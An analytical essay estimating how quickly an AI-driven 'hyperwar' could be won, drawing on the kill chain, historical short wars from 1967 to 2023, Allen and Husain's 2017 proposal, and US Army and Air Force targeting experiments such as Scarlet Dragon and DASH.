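# How fast could a hyperwar be fought and won?

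## What hyperwar means and what takes time in a war

Hyperwar is war in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes most of the decisions, too quickly for people to follow each one. Commanders would still set the goals and limits, but machines would choose targets, plan and carry out attacks, and adjust to the enemy's actions, thousands of times over, without human approval for each step. One side might win such a war in hours or days, or winning might still take weeks, months or years.

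In the Second World War, "hyperwar" referred to fighting in many theatres at once. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, gave the word its present sense in a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, which described a type of conflict with human decision making "almost entirely absent". Some Chinese military writers call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought the "battlefield singularity". No war yet fits Allen and Husain's description, so any estimate of a hyperwar's length has to be inferred from earlier wars, current weapons and experiments.

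People often confuse the question of when hyperwar might become possible with the question of how long one would last. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, answered both in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He guessed that something like hyperwar was 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to adopt new ways of fighting, though he expected machines to take over in cyberspace much sooner. He thought a clash in cyberspace would last minutes and an exchange of missiles about ten hours. The date depends on how fast the technology improves and how willing generals are to trust it. The ten hours depend largely on how fast missiles fly, so someone who expects hyperwar much sooner than 30 years from now can still accept that estimate.

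### Battles, campaigns and wars

Much of the writing on hyperwar's speed is about single fights. Allen and Husain illustrated hyperwar with an imagined attack on an American destroyer in 2027, which is over "in minutes". *Hyperwar*, a short introduction from the American Security Project, a think tank, also predicts battles "decided in minutes". Neither source estimates how long a whole war would last.

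A battle is a single fight. A campaign is a connected series of fights with a common objective. A war is the whole conflict, and it ends only when one side gives in, one side conquers the other, or the two settle. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual on operations adds a smaller unit, the engagement, which usually involves a brigade or less and lasts minutes or hours. It uses "battle" for a set of related engagements, typically between corps and divisions, over days or months. By that standard, the destroyer's fight is an engagement. The Army already expects engagements directed by people to last as little as minutes, so the new feature would be the number of decisions made in that time.

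*Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees, 2008) explains that "won" also means different things for a battle, a campaign and a war. The winner of a battle is usually plain from casualties, prisoners and ground taken, and the criteria for a campaign are nearly as clear. Winning a war is a political judgement about the state of affairs afterwards, and the two sides can judge differently. Bartholomees recounts that when an American colonel remarked after the Vietnam War that the United States had won all the battles, a North Vietnamese officer replied that this might be so, but that it was also irrelevant. At the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces had cut off one of the two Egyptian armies that had attacked across the Suez Canal and were in a position to destroy it. President Anwar Sadat could still tell Egyptians that they had won, because their troops had crossed the canal and stood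 up to Israel, and this claim of victory allowed him to make peace.

So a claim that AI could win a battle in minutes may well be true and still leave the length of the war open.

### The decision cycle and the kill chain

A decision cycle is the loop that anyone in a fight repeats. The American fighter pilot John Boyd broke it into four steps (observe, orient, decide, act), and soldiers call it the OODA loop. A warship's crew, for example, observes when its radar picks up an object, and orients by working out that the object is a hostile missile that will arrive in ninety seconds. The crew then decides which weapon to use, acts by firing it, and looks again because the shot has changed the situation. A side that completes the loop faster saves time and also leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists.

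The American Security Project distinguishes three roles for people in military decisions. Someone "in the loop" makes the choice after software has sorted the data. Someone "on the loop" watches a machine act and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships can work this way, finding and shooting at threats by itself. When people are "out of the loop", nobody intervenes. Hyperwar would leave people on the loop or out of it for most tactical decisions. The American Security Project expects people to keep making strategic decisions. If it is right, waiting for a cabinet to meet could still slow a war whose battles ran at machine speed.

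The kill chain is the decision cycle applied to one target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides it into six steps:

1. Find: sensors detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: analysts confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to attack.
3. Track: sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, the work goes back to fixing, and possibly to finding.
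4. Target: staff choose a weapon and the effect they want, check the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval.
5. Engage: the operator receives the order and attacks.
6. Assess: sensors look at the result, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

The fourth step can take the longest because it has so many requirements to satisfy. It consists mostly of gathering information, comparing options and asking permission, so it is an obvious place to use AI.

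In a 2003 air strike on Baghdad, most of the time passed before the bomber turned towards its target. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April, according to Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood of the city. Controllers re-routed a B-1 bomber towards the spot at 2:48, and by 3:00 there was a large crater. The steps before the re-routing took about 48 minutes, while flying there and dropping the bombs took at most about 12. This was considered medal-worthy speed at the time. The strike did not kill Saddam Hussein, whom American troops captured alive that December, and a quicker decision on the same report would have led to the same strike, only earlier.

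### Four kinds of time

Decision time is the time people or machines spend finding targets, planning and approving. Most of the 48 minutes in Baghdad were decision time. AI can cut this part most directly. Scharre gave the example of the US Army, which wants to get from a satellite image of a target to an artillery crew ready to fire at it more quickly. This now takes hours and might come down to minutes.

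Movement time is what weapons, troops and ships need to reach the place where they act. In Baghdad it was short because the bomber was already in the air. Benitez noted that a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound needs 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. He also noted that this part of the kill chain takes longer against a capable enemy, because strong air defences force attackers to launch from further away. Software can choose a better route or a closer launcher, but it does not make the missile fly faster.

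Supply time is the time spent bringing up, reloading or manufacturing what the fighting uses. Allen and Husain thought AI would simplify supply immensely, since robots need energy and ammunition but no food, clothing or field hospitals. Scharre pointed out that somebody still has to build the drones, carry them to the front and maintain them. Both can be right about the machines they have in mind. But ammunition matters most for the length of a war, and a force that finds targets faster will also use it up faster.

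Then there is the time to settle, which runs until the losing side stops fighting or accepts terms. Bartholomees wrote it as a formula, taken from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz:

R = M × W

R is a country's power to resist, M the means it has and W the strength of its will. An attacker wins as R approaches zero, and can reduce R by lowering either M or W. Destroying weapons and headquarters lowers M directly, but it lowers W only if the people on the other side conclude that resistance is futile, which may take time. Bartholomees held that victory ultimately depends on breaking the enemy's will, because nobody can remove the last means of resistance; in theory there is always one more soldier with a knife. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a conqueror can occupy a country whose army has gone and have police deal with the few people who still resist. But it holds for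 any war in which the winner does not occupy the loser, such as one fought only with missiles and drones.

In a talk summarised in *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen argued that speed can itself break an opponent's will. Moving quickly through the decision cycle, he said, would leave opponents no time to complete their own and so bring about their "moral collapse". If this were true of governments as well as of units in the field, the time needed to reach a settlement would shrink along with the other stages of the war. In the closest older parallel, theorists of strategic bombing expected attacks on cities to break the will of governments and peoples, but Bartholomees judges that their theory has "yet to work unambiguously".

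### What a faster decision saves

Suppose that AI speeds up one part of a task and leaves the rest alone. If that part takes up a share p of the total time, and AI makes it k times faster, then the whole task runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. The term (1 − p) is the part that has not changed, and p/k is what remains of the part that has.

In an example with invented numbers, a strike takes six hours from first detection to the check on the result, and deciding takes two of those hours. If AI cuts the two hours to one minute, the strike takes four hours and one minute, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Here p, the share of the time spent deciding, is one third, and k, the factor by which AI speeds up deciding, is 120. An infinitely fast computer would save only one more minute. With p fixed, the speed-up of the whole strike can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

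The speedup therefore depends on p, the share of the total time spent deciding. If deciding had taken five of the six hours, the same one-minute decision would have cut the strike to 61 minutes, making it nearly six times faster. In Baghdad, p was about 0.8 if we generously count all 48 minutes before the bomber turned as decision time, so AI could at most have cut the hour to 12 minutes. The gain is largest when the weapon is already close to the target, as with artillery near the front or a gun on a ship's deck. It shrinks as distances grow, and shrinks further over a whole war if most of the days are spent moving armies, replacing missiles and waiting for a government to change its mind.

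The formula holds only if the steps follow one another, and often they do not. The U.S. Air Force advises its staff to run them at the same time when a target is fleeting, and an armed drone can find and fix a target almost in a single step. Since 2004 the U.S. Navy has had a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, so they can keep choosing a target after launch. If the two hours of deciding in the example already took place while a missile was on its way, cutting them to a minute would save no time. But if AI made it safe to launch first and decide during the flight, it could remove all of the decision time from the total, leaving the flight time unchanged.

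Many strikes can also run in parallel, which may matter more than how long each one takes. The US Air Force's planned strikes already work like this. Its staff usually take 72 to 96 hours to prepare an order covering 24 hours of operations, but they have about five orders at different stages at once, so a new one is ready every day. AI could similarly let an air force carry out many more strikes in a day, even if each took about as long as before, by taking over work for which there were never enough people. Joseph Votel, who led American forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that his command often left information unused for lack of analysts.

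Schogol also reported a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that in the recent fighting against Iran the US military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That is an average of one target about every three minutes. This rate depends on how many strikes the force could run at the same time, so it does not show how long a single strike took. On its own, it also does not show how many of the 2,000 targets the same force could have attacked without AI.

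The length of a campaign, though, may depend on how many targets the attacker can strike each day. An attacker with a list of 6,000 targets needs twelve days at 500 a day and three days at 2,000, even if each strike takes as long as before. Faster analysis shortens the campaign only until something else runs short. Again only as an illustration, 100 teams of analysts who each need two hours per target could prepare 1,200 targets a day. With software that does the job in one minute, they could prepare 144,000. In 2017, by Benitez's count, the US Air Force was building up a stock of about 25,000 stand-off weapons, which crews release from a distance. At one weapon per target, that pace would use up the whole stock in a little over four hours.

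## Fast victories before AI: 1967, 1991, 2003 and 2023

Wars between states usually last months. *Durations of wars* (freerangestats.info, 2026) calculated their lengths using data from the Correlates of War project, a widely used academic dataset. From 1823 to 2003, the median war lasted 139 days. The mean was higher, at 408 days, because a few wars went on for years. The longest, the main phase of the Vietnam War, lasted 3,734 days, and the shortest, the 1969 "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador, lasted four. About a third of the wars were over within 74 days, which is how long the war on Iran had been going on when the analysis appeared in May 2026.

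Wars did not become clearly shorter or longer over those 180 years, even though the telegraph, radio and the computer arrived in that period and let commanders decide sooner. This is only weak evidence that faster decisions don't shorten wars by themselves, because both sides usually got the new equipment. A large lead for one side might have a different effect.

Other counts differ. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives an average of 2.1 years for the 38 wars between states since 1946, though with so few wars, Vietnam alone accounts for about three months of that average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote *How Does It End?* in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. It used Uppsala University data, which include much smaller conflicts. In those data, 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended within 30 days, lasting eight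 days on average, and another 25% ended within a year.

Short wars are fairly common, but many end without a winner. Of the wars that ended within a month, 44% ended in a ceasefire or a peace agreement. *How wars end* (2022), from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, found a decisive outcome in only about a fifth of the 63 wars between states from 1946 to 2005. CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?* puts the share that ended in victory for either side at 30%. Short, decisive wars are therefore unusual, and the victories of 1967, 1991, 2003 and 2023 are exceptions.

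### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991, sent in ground troops on 24 February and stopped fighting on 28 February after freeing Kuwait. Correll, Reynolds and colleagues (2017), in *Desert Storm*, count 43 days of fighting, the first 38 in the air. The ground war took about 100 hours.

The coalition had spent five and a half months preparing. American fighters were patrolling the Saudi border 38 hours after receiving their orders, but American tanks did not arrive in strength until late September. By the end of December the coalition had 2,614 aircraft in place. The airlift, still the largest in history when Correll and colleagues wrote, carried more than 482,000 passengers and 513,000 tons of cargo. Iraq did nothing to interrupt the buildup, which Correll and colleagues call a critical mistake.

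The 1991 Gulf War ended about 210 days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and 168 of those days passed before the coalition began bombing. If AI had halved the time spent fighting, the total would have fallen by only about a tenth.

Some writers at the time called this a "hyperwar". *Defense News*, a trade newspaper, ran an article under the headline "Combat Enters Hyperwar Era", and an anonymous essay of the early 1990s, *Hyperwar: The Legacy of Desert Storm*, also used the word. It meant a surprise attack with precision weapons and stealth aircraft, so intense and constant that the enemy had no lull in which to recover. People still made the decisions, but the essay predicted that later weapons would find and destroy moving vehicles by themselves. It also said that future attackers could skip the long build-up by striking from thousands of miles away.

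### Warden's parallel attack

The theory behind the opening attack came largely from John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who ran a planning group in the Pentagon. He set it out in *Air Theory for the Twenty-first Century*, a chapter in a book from Air University, the Air Force's centre for educating officers. The chapter describes a country as five rings, with the leadership in the middle, then essentials such as electricity and oil, then roads and factories, then the population, and finally the armed forces on the outside. Warden argued that because only the leaders can agree to give in, everything an attacker does should aim to change their minds or leave them unable to act. He thought of the army as a shield and saw no reason to make destroying it the goal.

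Warden estimated that a country has only a few hundred vital targets, each with about ten points to aim at. These targets are hard to repair and tend to be small and expensive, with few spares. If an attacker hits one or two a day, the defender has time to repair them, move guns to the next likely target and strike back. Hitting most of them almost at once causes more damage than repair crews can handle. Warden called this parallel attack and compared it to death by a thousand cuts.

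Older air campaigns attacked targets in series, starting with the radars and missile sites at the edge of the defences, then the airfields, and only later the targets the planners most wanted to hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* puts the Second World War campaign against Germany's aircraft and ball-bearing factories at seven months and the one against its oil at six, long enough for the Germans to recover elsewhere.

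Two inventions, guided bombs and stealth aircraft, allowed the coalition to do better. With guided bombs, one aircraft could do what had once taken hundreds. Stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting, needed no escorts. In one comparison from the magazine, a conventional force of 41 aircraft attacked one target with three aim points, while 20 F-117 stealth aircraft attacked 37 aim points in areas that were just as dangerous.

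A third gain came from planning alone. The first version of the plan called for destroying Iraq's air defence centres completely, but there were not enough F-117s to do that everywhere at once. Planners then realised that putting a centre out of action for a few hours was as good as destroying it, so they assigned fewer bombs to each one. The F-117s attacked 76 targets on the first day, instead of the two they would have attacked under the traditional approach. Planning software might find more savings of this kind, which would speed up a campaign without extra aircraft.

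The coalition hit more than 50 targets in the first 90 minutes. In the first 24 hours it flew about 1,300 offensive sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) against 152 targets, more targets than the Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in Britain, had hit in 1942 and 1943 together. Correll and colleagues give a wider count of 2,775 sorties for the same day. The lights went out in Baghdad within minutes and stayed out until the ceasefire. Part of the speed came from starting early. Seven B-52 bombers had left Louisiana nearly twelve hours before the first bombs fell, so that their missiles would arrive on the first night.

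Iraq nevertheless fought on for six weeks. Warden thought that Saddam Hussein did not understand for several weeks what the bombing was doing, and might otherwise have asked for peace on the first morning. Saddam knew little about modern air attack, and the first strikes had cut so many communications that damage reports could hardly reach him. If this is right, the two aims of parallel attack conflict, because cutting a government's communications paralyses it but also keeps news of the damage from the one person who could surrender. Warden concluded that an attacker may have to give the enemy accurate figures for the enemy's own losses.

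The difficulty would be greater in a faster war. A government that lost most of its forces in an afternoon might need days to find out, which could delay the "moral collapse" that Allen expected speed to cause.

### What decided the Gulf War

Warden's original plan, Instant Thunder, aimed at Iraq's leaders, communications, infrastructure, air force and air defences, and left the army alone. Charles Horner, who commanded the coalition's air forces, thought this ignored Iraq's most dangerous force. According to *Toward a More Nuanced View of Airpower and Operation Desert Storm* (Dietz, 2021), Horner sent Warden back to Washington and had another team, including some of Warden's staff, rewrite the plan. The new version kept much of Instant Thunder and added a long campaign against Iraqi troops.

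Dietz, a former fighter pilot who teaches history at the US Air Force Academy, argues that this addition won the war. Nearly 40% of all sorties went against the Iraqi army, striking more than 27,000 targets, and that share rose to more than 90% of strike sorties as the ground invasion approached. The attacks on the leadership neither isolated Saddam nor stopped him from ruling, and planners had largely given them up by the last week of bombing.

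Warden still maintained in 1997 that the strategic attacks had been the most effective use of air power in the war. Correll and colleagues, including Warden, also hold that Saddam had lost control of his forces by the first sunrise, but their overall case for air power rests partly on the weeks of bombing that wore down the army. Warden's supporters can fairly reply to Dietz that attacking leaders has not had much of a test, since by Dietz's own account leaders received fewer attacks than any other category of target.

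Dietz has the better case, judging by the timing. The parallel attack had most of its effect in the first days, yet Iraq's army was still in Kuwait 38 days later and left only after ground troops had moved in. But the short ground war followed a long bombing campaign, so nobody can test what either would have achieved alone.

The dispute matters for how much time AI could save. If Dietz is right, the coalition spent much of the six weeks destroying the Iraqi army piece by piece, at an average of more than 600 targets a day. Software that found tanks and guns faster could have shortened that, until the coalition ran short of aircraft or bombs. If Warden is right, the coalition did the decisive damage in a day and then largely waited for Saddam to grasp it, so finding targets faster would have saved very little time.

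### Whether one victory proves a revolution

Lohide (1995), in *Desert Storm's Siren Song*, objected to calling the Gulf War a revolution. A US Air Force major, Lohide accepted that the opening blows had paralysed Iraq, and that the coalition had arranged its forces in a new way, concentrated in time but spread out in space. But Lohide argued that the war was only one success, which could have been an accident. Napoleon's method of forcing a single decisive battle counted as a revolution because armies used it repeatedly for decades. So did Ulysses S. Grant's method in the American Civil War, which wore the enemy down through many operations at once, and which the Second World War confirmed.

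Air power's supporters replied that technology was now changing too quickly to wait decades for confirmation, and that a force that waited would have outdated weapons. The same argument could be made about hyperwar today. It is a good reason to prepare for the possibility, but it is not evidence that such a war would be short.

Lohide also pointed out that Iraq was a convenient enemy, a centralised state with headquarters, power stations and an army in the open that aircraft could find and hit. In Somalia, where American troops had recently fought clan militias, there was no centre to paralyse, and any gunman could matter as much as any other. Richard Szafranski, another Air Force colonel, made a similar criticism in the Air University book, where the editors report the view that Warden's theory suits smaller industrial states and does little against insurgents. Szafranski also denied that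 the theory was new, since American plans for nuclear war had called for hitting everything at once long before Warden drew the five rings.

### 1967, 2003 and 2023

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and most of Syria's soon afterwards. With little threat from the air, Israeli tanks broke through the Egyptian lines and drove across the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal. Israel won control of the air within hours, but the war took six days, largely because armies had to cover the ground and because Israel was also fighting Jordan and Syria.

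Those six days did not settle the conflict. Egypt bought better missiles from the Soviet Union and shot down 20 Israeli jets in six months in 1970. In an earlier monograph, also called *Desert Storm's Siren Song*, Lohide (1994) wrote that the easy victory had convinced Israeli commanders that their aircraft and tanks were unbeatable. They dismissed the new missiles and were badly prepared when Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. Israel and Egypt did not sign a peace treaty until 1979, twelve years after the six-day war.

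In 2003 American and British forces invaded Iraq from Kuwait and took Baghdad in three weeks. Of the four cases, this is the closest to what supporters of hyperwar envision, because the Americans completed each decision cycle much faster than the Iraqis. Bombing had knocked out Iraqi headquarters and radio links. Iraqi commanders would learn where the American troops were and order a response, but by the time their units moved, the Americans had left that position.

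Capturing Baghdad did not end the fighting. Before the invasion, Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, had said that the war could last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. *Predictions of War Duration* (2025) compares this forecast with the war's actual length of eight years. Rumsfeld was about right on the campaign against the Iraqi army. But the insurgents who fought on had no headquarters whose loss would have stopped them, and the Americans' ability to act faster than a conventional army's commanders gave little advantage against roadside bombs.

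Azerbaijan's 2023 victory in Nagorno-Karabakh was the quickest of the four. This mountainous region lies inside Azerbaijan, but ethnic Armenians had governed it since the 1990s with Armenia's support. Azerbaijan won back much of the surrounding land, and part of the region itself, in a 44-day war in 2020. In December 2022 Azerbaijanis blocked the only road from Armenia, and over the next nine months food, fuel and medicine ran short. Azerbaijan attacked on 19 September 2023, and the next day the local authorities agreed to disarm. No insurgency followed, because nearly the whole population, more than 100,000 Armenians, fled within about two weeks.

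The one day of fighting in 2023 completed a defeat that had taken three years. The Armenians had lost their best defensive positions in the 2020 war, and the blockade had worn them down. Armenia itself stayed out, and the Russian peacekeepers did not stop the attack.

### What the fast victories had in common

| | 1967 | 1991 | 2003 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fighting | Six days | 43 days | Three weeks | One day |
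| Preparation | Years of planning and practice for the air strike | Five and a half months of deployment | Months of build-up in Kuwait | A war in 2020, then a nine-month blockade |
| Surprise | Almost complete | Only in timing and method | Little | The date, though the troop build-up was visible |
| Opponent | Several armies, soon without air cover | A large army without allies | An army weakened by 1991 and years of sanctions | A small, isolated force |
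| Distance on the ground | About 125 miles to the Suez Canal | About 150 miles into Iraq | About 300 miles to Baghdad | A few dozen miles |
| Aim | Defeat the neighbouring armies | Free Kuwait | Replace the government | Take one small region |

All four attackers had prepared for months or years and fought opponents who were weak, isolated or unable to protect themselves from the air. These advantages had little to do with how quickly anyone made decisions during the fighting. A side with AI might be able to create some of these advantages, for example by finding and destroying air defences that would otherwise have held out for weeks. It would still need its forces within reach of the enemy.

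Surprise seems to matter less to the speed of a victory than accounts of 1967 suggest. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, found that strategic surprise had little effect, on average, on how long wars lasted. They found evidence that strategy, terrain and the two sides' capabilities did have an effect. In 1991 and 2003 Iraq knew for months that an attack was likely, and lost quickly anyway. But 1967 may be an exception, because Israel probably could not have destroyed so many aircraft on the ground if Egypt had been expecting an attack that morning.

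The attacker's aim had a large effect on how long each war took to finish. In 1991 the coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, which Saddam could accept and still stay in power. In 2003 the Americans wanted to replace his government and then had to protect the new one. They faced a weaker opponent than in 1991 and reached Baghdad in half the time the earlier war had taken, but they were still fighting years later. In 2023 Azerbaijan also wanted to remove a government, the local one in Nagorno-Karabakh, but the territory was small and the people left.

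Looking only at quick victories is misleading, because attackers with many of the same advantages have failed. Iraq shared a border with Iran and attacked in 1980, when revolution and purges had weakened Iran's army, but the war lasted eight years. In 2022 Russian leaders and many outside experts expected Ukraine to fall within two weeks, but it did not. The conditions in the table probably make a quick victory more likely, but they don't come close to guaranteeing one.

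Formal models remove little of this uncertainty. According to *Predictions of War Duration*, Bennett and Stam's best model, fitted to 78 wars, was off by a factor of 3.3 on average. For a predicted 30-day war, an error of that size would mean that the war actually lasted either nine days or more than three months.

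## Faster decisions: the hyperwar proposal of 2017 and the experiments since

In the quick victories from 1967 to 2023, people made nearly all the decisions. "On Hyperwar", Allen and Husain's 2017 article, predicted that machines would take over most such decisions, and ranked this change with cavalry, the rifled musket and Germany's Blitzkrieg. Nobody can test the whole prediction without a war, but since 2020 the US Army and Air Force have run experiments on the easiest part to measure, how quickly software can find targets and plan attacks on them.

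### Allen and Husain's argument

C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) lists the four changes that Allen and Husain expected: almost unlimited capacity for command, many actions at once, simpler supply, and missions that can change in an instant.

An army can make only as many decisions as its trained officers have time for, and tired officers make worse ones. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, Husain and Allen point out that software does not tire and that an army can copy it cheaply. An army could then have as many planners as it has computers to run them. Husain told C4ISRNET that AI would shrink the decision cycle "to nothingness".

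An attacker would turn this speed into victories by taking many actions at once. The attacker needs to be stronger only at the point of attack, and only until the enemy can send help. Software could find a weak point, direct drones to strike it from several directions, then scatter them and repeat the attack elsewhere. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) described software that could do this by dividing the battlefield into cells, comparing the two sides' strength in each cell over a set time, and looking for the smallest movement of its own forces that would do the most damage. No human commander could keep up with thousands of such comparisons as they changed.

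An old model of combat gives an idea of how much this could achieve. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued that, when everyone on one side can shoot at everyone on the other, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If A drones fight B equally good drones until B are all destroyed, the number left is

√(A² − B²)

Suppose 100 drones meet 300. The larger force destroys the smaller one and has about 283 drones left. But if the 300 are spread out in ten groups of 30, and the 100 attack one group at a time, the smaller force destroys all ten groups and has about 32 drones left.

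The smaller force still has to fly from one fight to the next. If the groups are 50 kilometres apart and the drones fly at 100 kilometres an hour, the nine trips take four and a half hours, however fast the software is. The defenders can use that time to join up. If the seven remaining groups do so after the third fight, their 210 drones face about 85, and the attacker loses. So the attacker also needs to hide what is happening, cut the defenders' communications or start with drones already close to every group.

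Allen and Husain argue that supply would be simpler mostly because robots can do without things that soldiers need. In a 2018 follow-up for the U.S. Naval Institute, they also imagined "dark factories", where robots would build simple drones. These factories could ease the shortage of weapons in a long war, but they would still need time and materials.

### The durations they give

"On Hyperwar" imagines an attack on the American destroyer that lasts minutes, which is the closest the article comes to a timetable. A cyberattack blinds the ship's sensors and locks the crew out of its defences before the first drone arrives. The drones then strike in waves. Sailors get some of the weapons working again but can't react fast enough, because they have only seconds to make each decision. This is the start of a much wider attack on the United States, for which the article gives no duration.

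The count of minutes also excludes the time spent on preparation. Somebody first had to break into the ship's computers without the crew noticing and bring the drones within range. The Israeli air strike of 1967 likewise took years to plan, though it was carried out in a morning.

The same year, Allen helped to write another naval scenario with the strategist Julian Lindley-French and two other retired commanders. *Future War NATO* (Lindley-French, 2017) outlines its two versions of a battle with Russia off Norway's North Cape in 2025. NATO's ships lose in one version because the allies had not invested in AI and drone swarms, and defend themselves successfully in the other because they had. A large lead in AI might therefore bring a quick victory, while two well-prepared sides could block each other and fight for much longer.

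The later texts also give no length for a war. The 2018 article predicts war at "speeds we cannot fully anticipate". The book extract predicts a "near-instantaneous response", but this describes one turn of the decision cycle, and a war may contain millions of turns.

Allen and Husain also had a commercial interest in the idea. Husain ran SparkCognition, which sold AI to defence and other industries, and Allen sat on its board. Their interest doesn't justify dismissing the argument, but it makes independent evidence more important.

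### The battlefield singularity

Chinese officers reached a similar idea slightly earlier. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college in Nanjing, wrote in the Chinese military press about a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, which would force people to hand most decisions to machines. That month the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game that had seemed to require the sort of intuition people expect of generals. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who brought Chen's idea to Western readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found that the match had deeply impressed Chinese military thinkers.

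Go players see the whole board, take turns under fixed rules, and make moves that take effect immediately. In a war, a commander may not know where the enemy is and has to wait for forces to move.

Kania presented the singularity as the speculation of some officers, not as official doctrine. Many Chinese specialists have been more cautious. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The articles' writers doubted that China's armed forces had enough good data, secure enough networks or reliable ways to test AI before using it in combat.

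Bresnick's articles dated from 2022 or earlier. AI has improved greatly since then, and doubts about whether software can reason well enough to plan are now much weaker. But a better model does not by itself provide data about an enemy that a country has never fought, or keep a radio link open under jamming.

### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which has to be ready to deploy anywhere at short notice, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2020. Soldiers practise finding and identifying possible targets, ruling out the unlawful ones, choosing a weapon and, in the later stages of an exercise, firing live rounds. The Maven Smart System supports this work by gathering data from satellites and other sensors, marking objects that may be targets and sending strike requests up the chain of command.

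In the first exercise, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open on a base in North Carolina. The system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. According to C4ISRNET, John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said at a 2024 conference that passing on the target had taken 743 minutes, more than twelve hours, and that the same step now took less than one minute.

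Much of that saving may have come from connecting the two services' computers and practising together. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a process without Maven in which staff manually collect data, ask permission and match weapons to targets. Ordinary software that routes requests to the right person could save hours of this work without any automated target recognition.

Cutting the process from twelve hours to a minute may let a force hit targets it would otherwise always miss, because information about a target goes out of date. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) gave mobile missile launchers as an example. If a launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes, a twelve-hour process finishes long after it has moved, while a one-minute process leaves 29 minutes for a weapon to get there.

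Maven also reduced the number of people needed. Probasco reports that a team of about 20 matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. However, Probasco's evidence came largely from interviews with people who had built or used Maven, and the 2003 cell was handling targets in actual combat.

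The exercises have since tested movement as well. In December 2025, soldiers practised rushing a rocket launcher into action from a transport plane while Maven sent it target data, according to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. A crew that receives its targets on the way can fire soon after landing.

### What 1,000 targets an hour would require

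According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike. One person working through the targets in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, which is too little time for anyone to check an image and the likely harm to civilians.

A headquarters would split the work, though. With 50 teams in parallel, each team would handle 20 targets an hour and could spend three minutes on each one. The time available per target is 3.6 seconds multiplied by the number of teams.

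| Teams working at once | Targets per team per hour | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 50 | 72 seconds |
| 50 | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | One every two hours | 2 hours |

The 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per target if everyone worked alone, and less if two people had to agree. A staff as large as the one in 2003 would have two hours for each. The more the Army uses AI to reduce staff, the less it can use it to give each target more attention.

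Teams would have more time for difficult targets if they could dismiss the easy ones quickly. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 are plainly not worth striking and take 30 seconds each. Fifty teams would then have 13 minutes for each of the remaining 200. But the whole process can run no faster than its slowest step. If a single commander had to approve those 200 in the same hour, he or she would have 18 seconds for each, and would have to delegate, approve targets in groups or let the queue grow.

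Maven's actual pace seems to be well below the goal. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. 5,000 a day is about 208 an hour. That is still about ten times the 21 targets an hour that US forces struck on average in the 96 hours of fighting against Iran that Stanley described, though processing a target is only one step towards striking it.

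### DASH

The US Air Force has tested software for a later step, deciding which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first was a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025. Programmers there built prototype tools alongside the people who would use them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

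The second experiment, later that year, asked staff and software to solve the same kind of problem, proposing ways to attack a set of targets with a fixed mix of aircraft and weapons. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives the results from a speech by Major General Robert Claude. The staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore about 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan.

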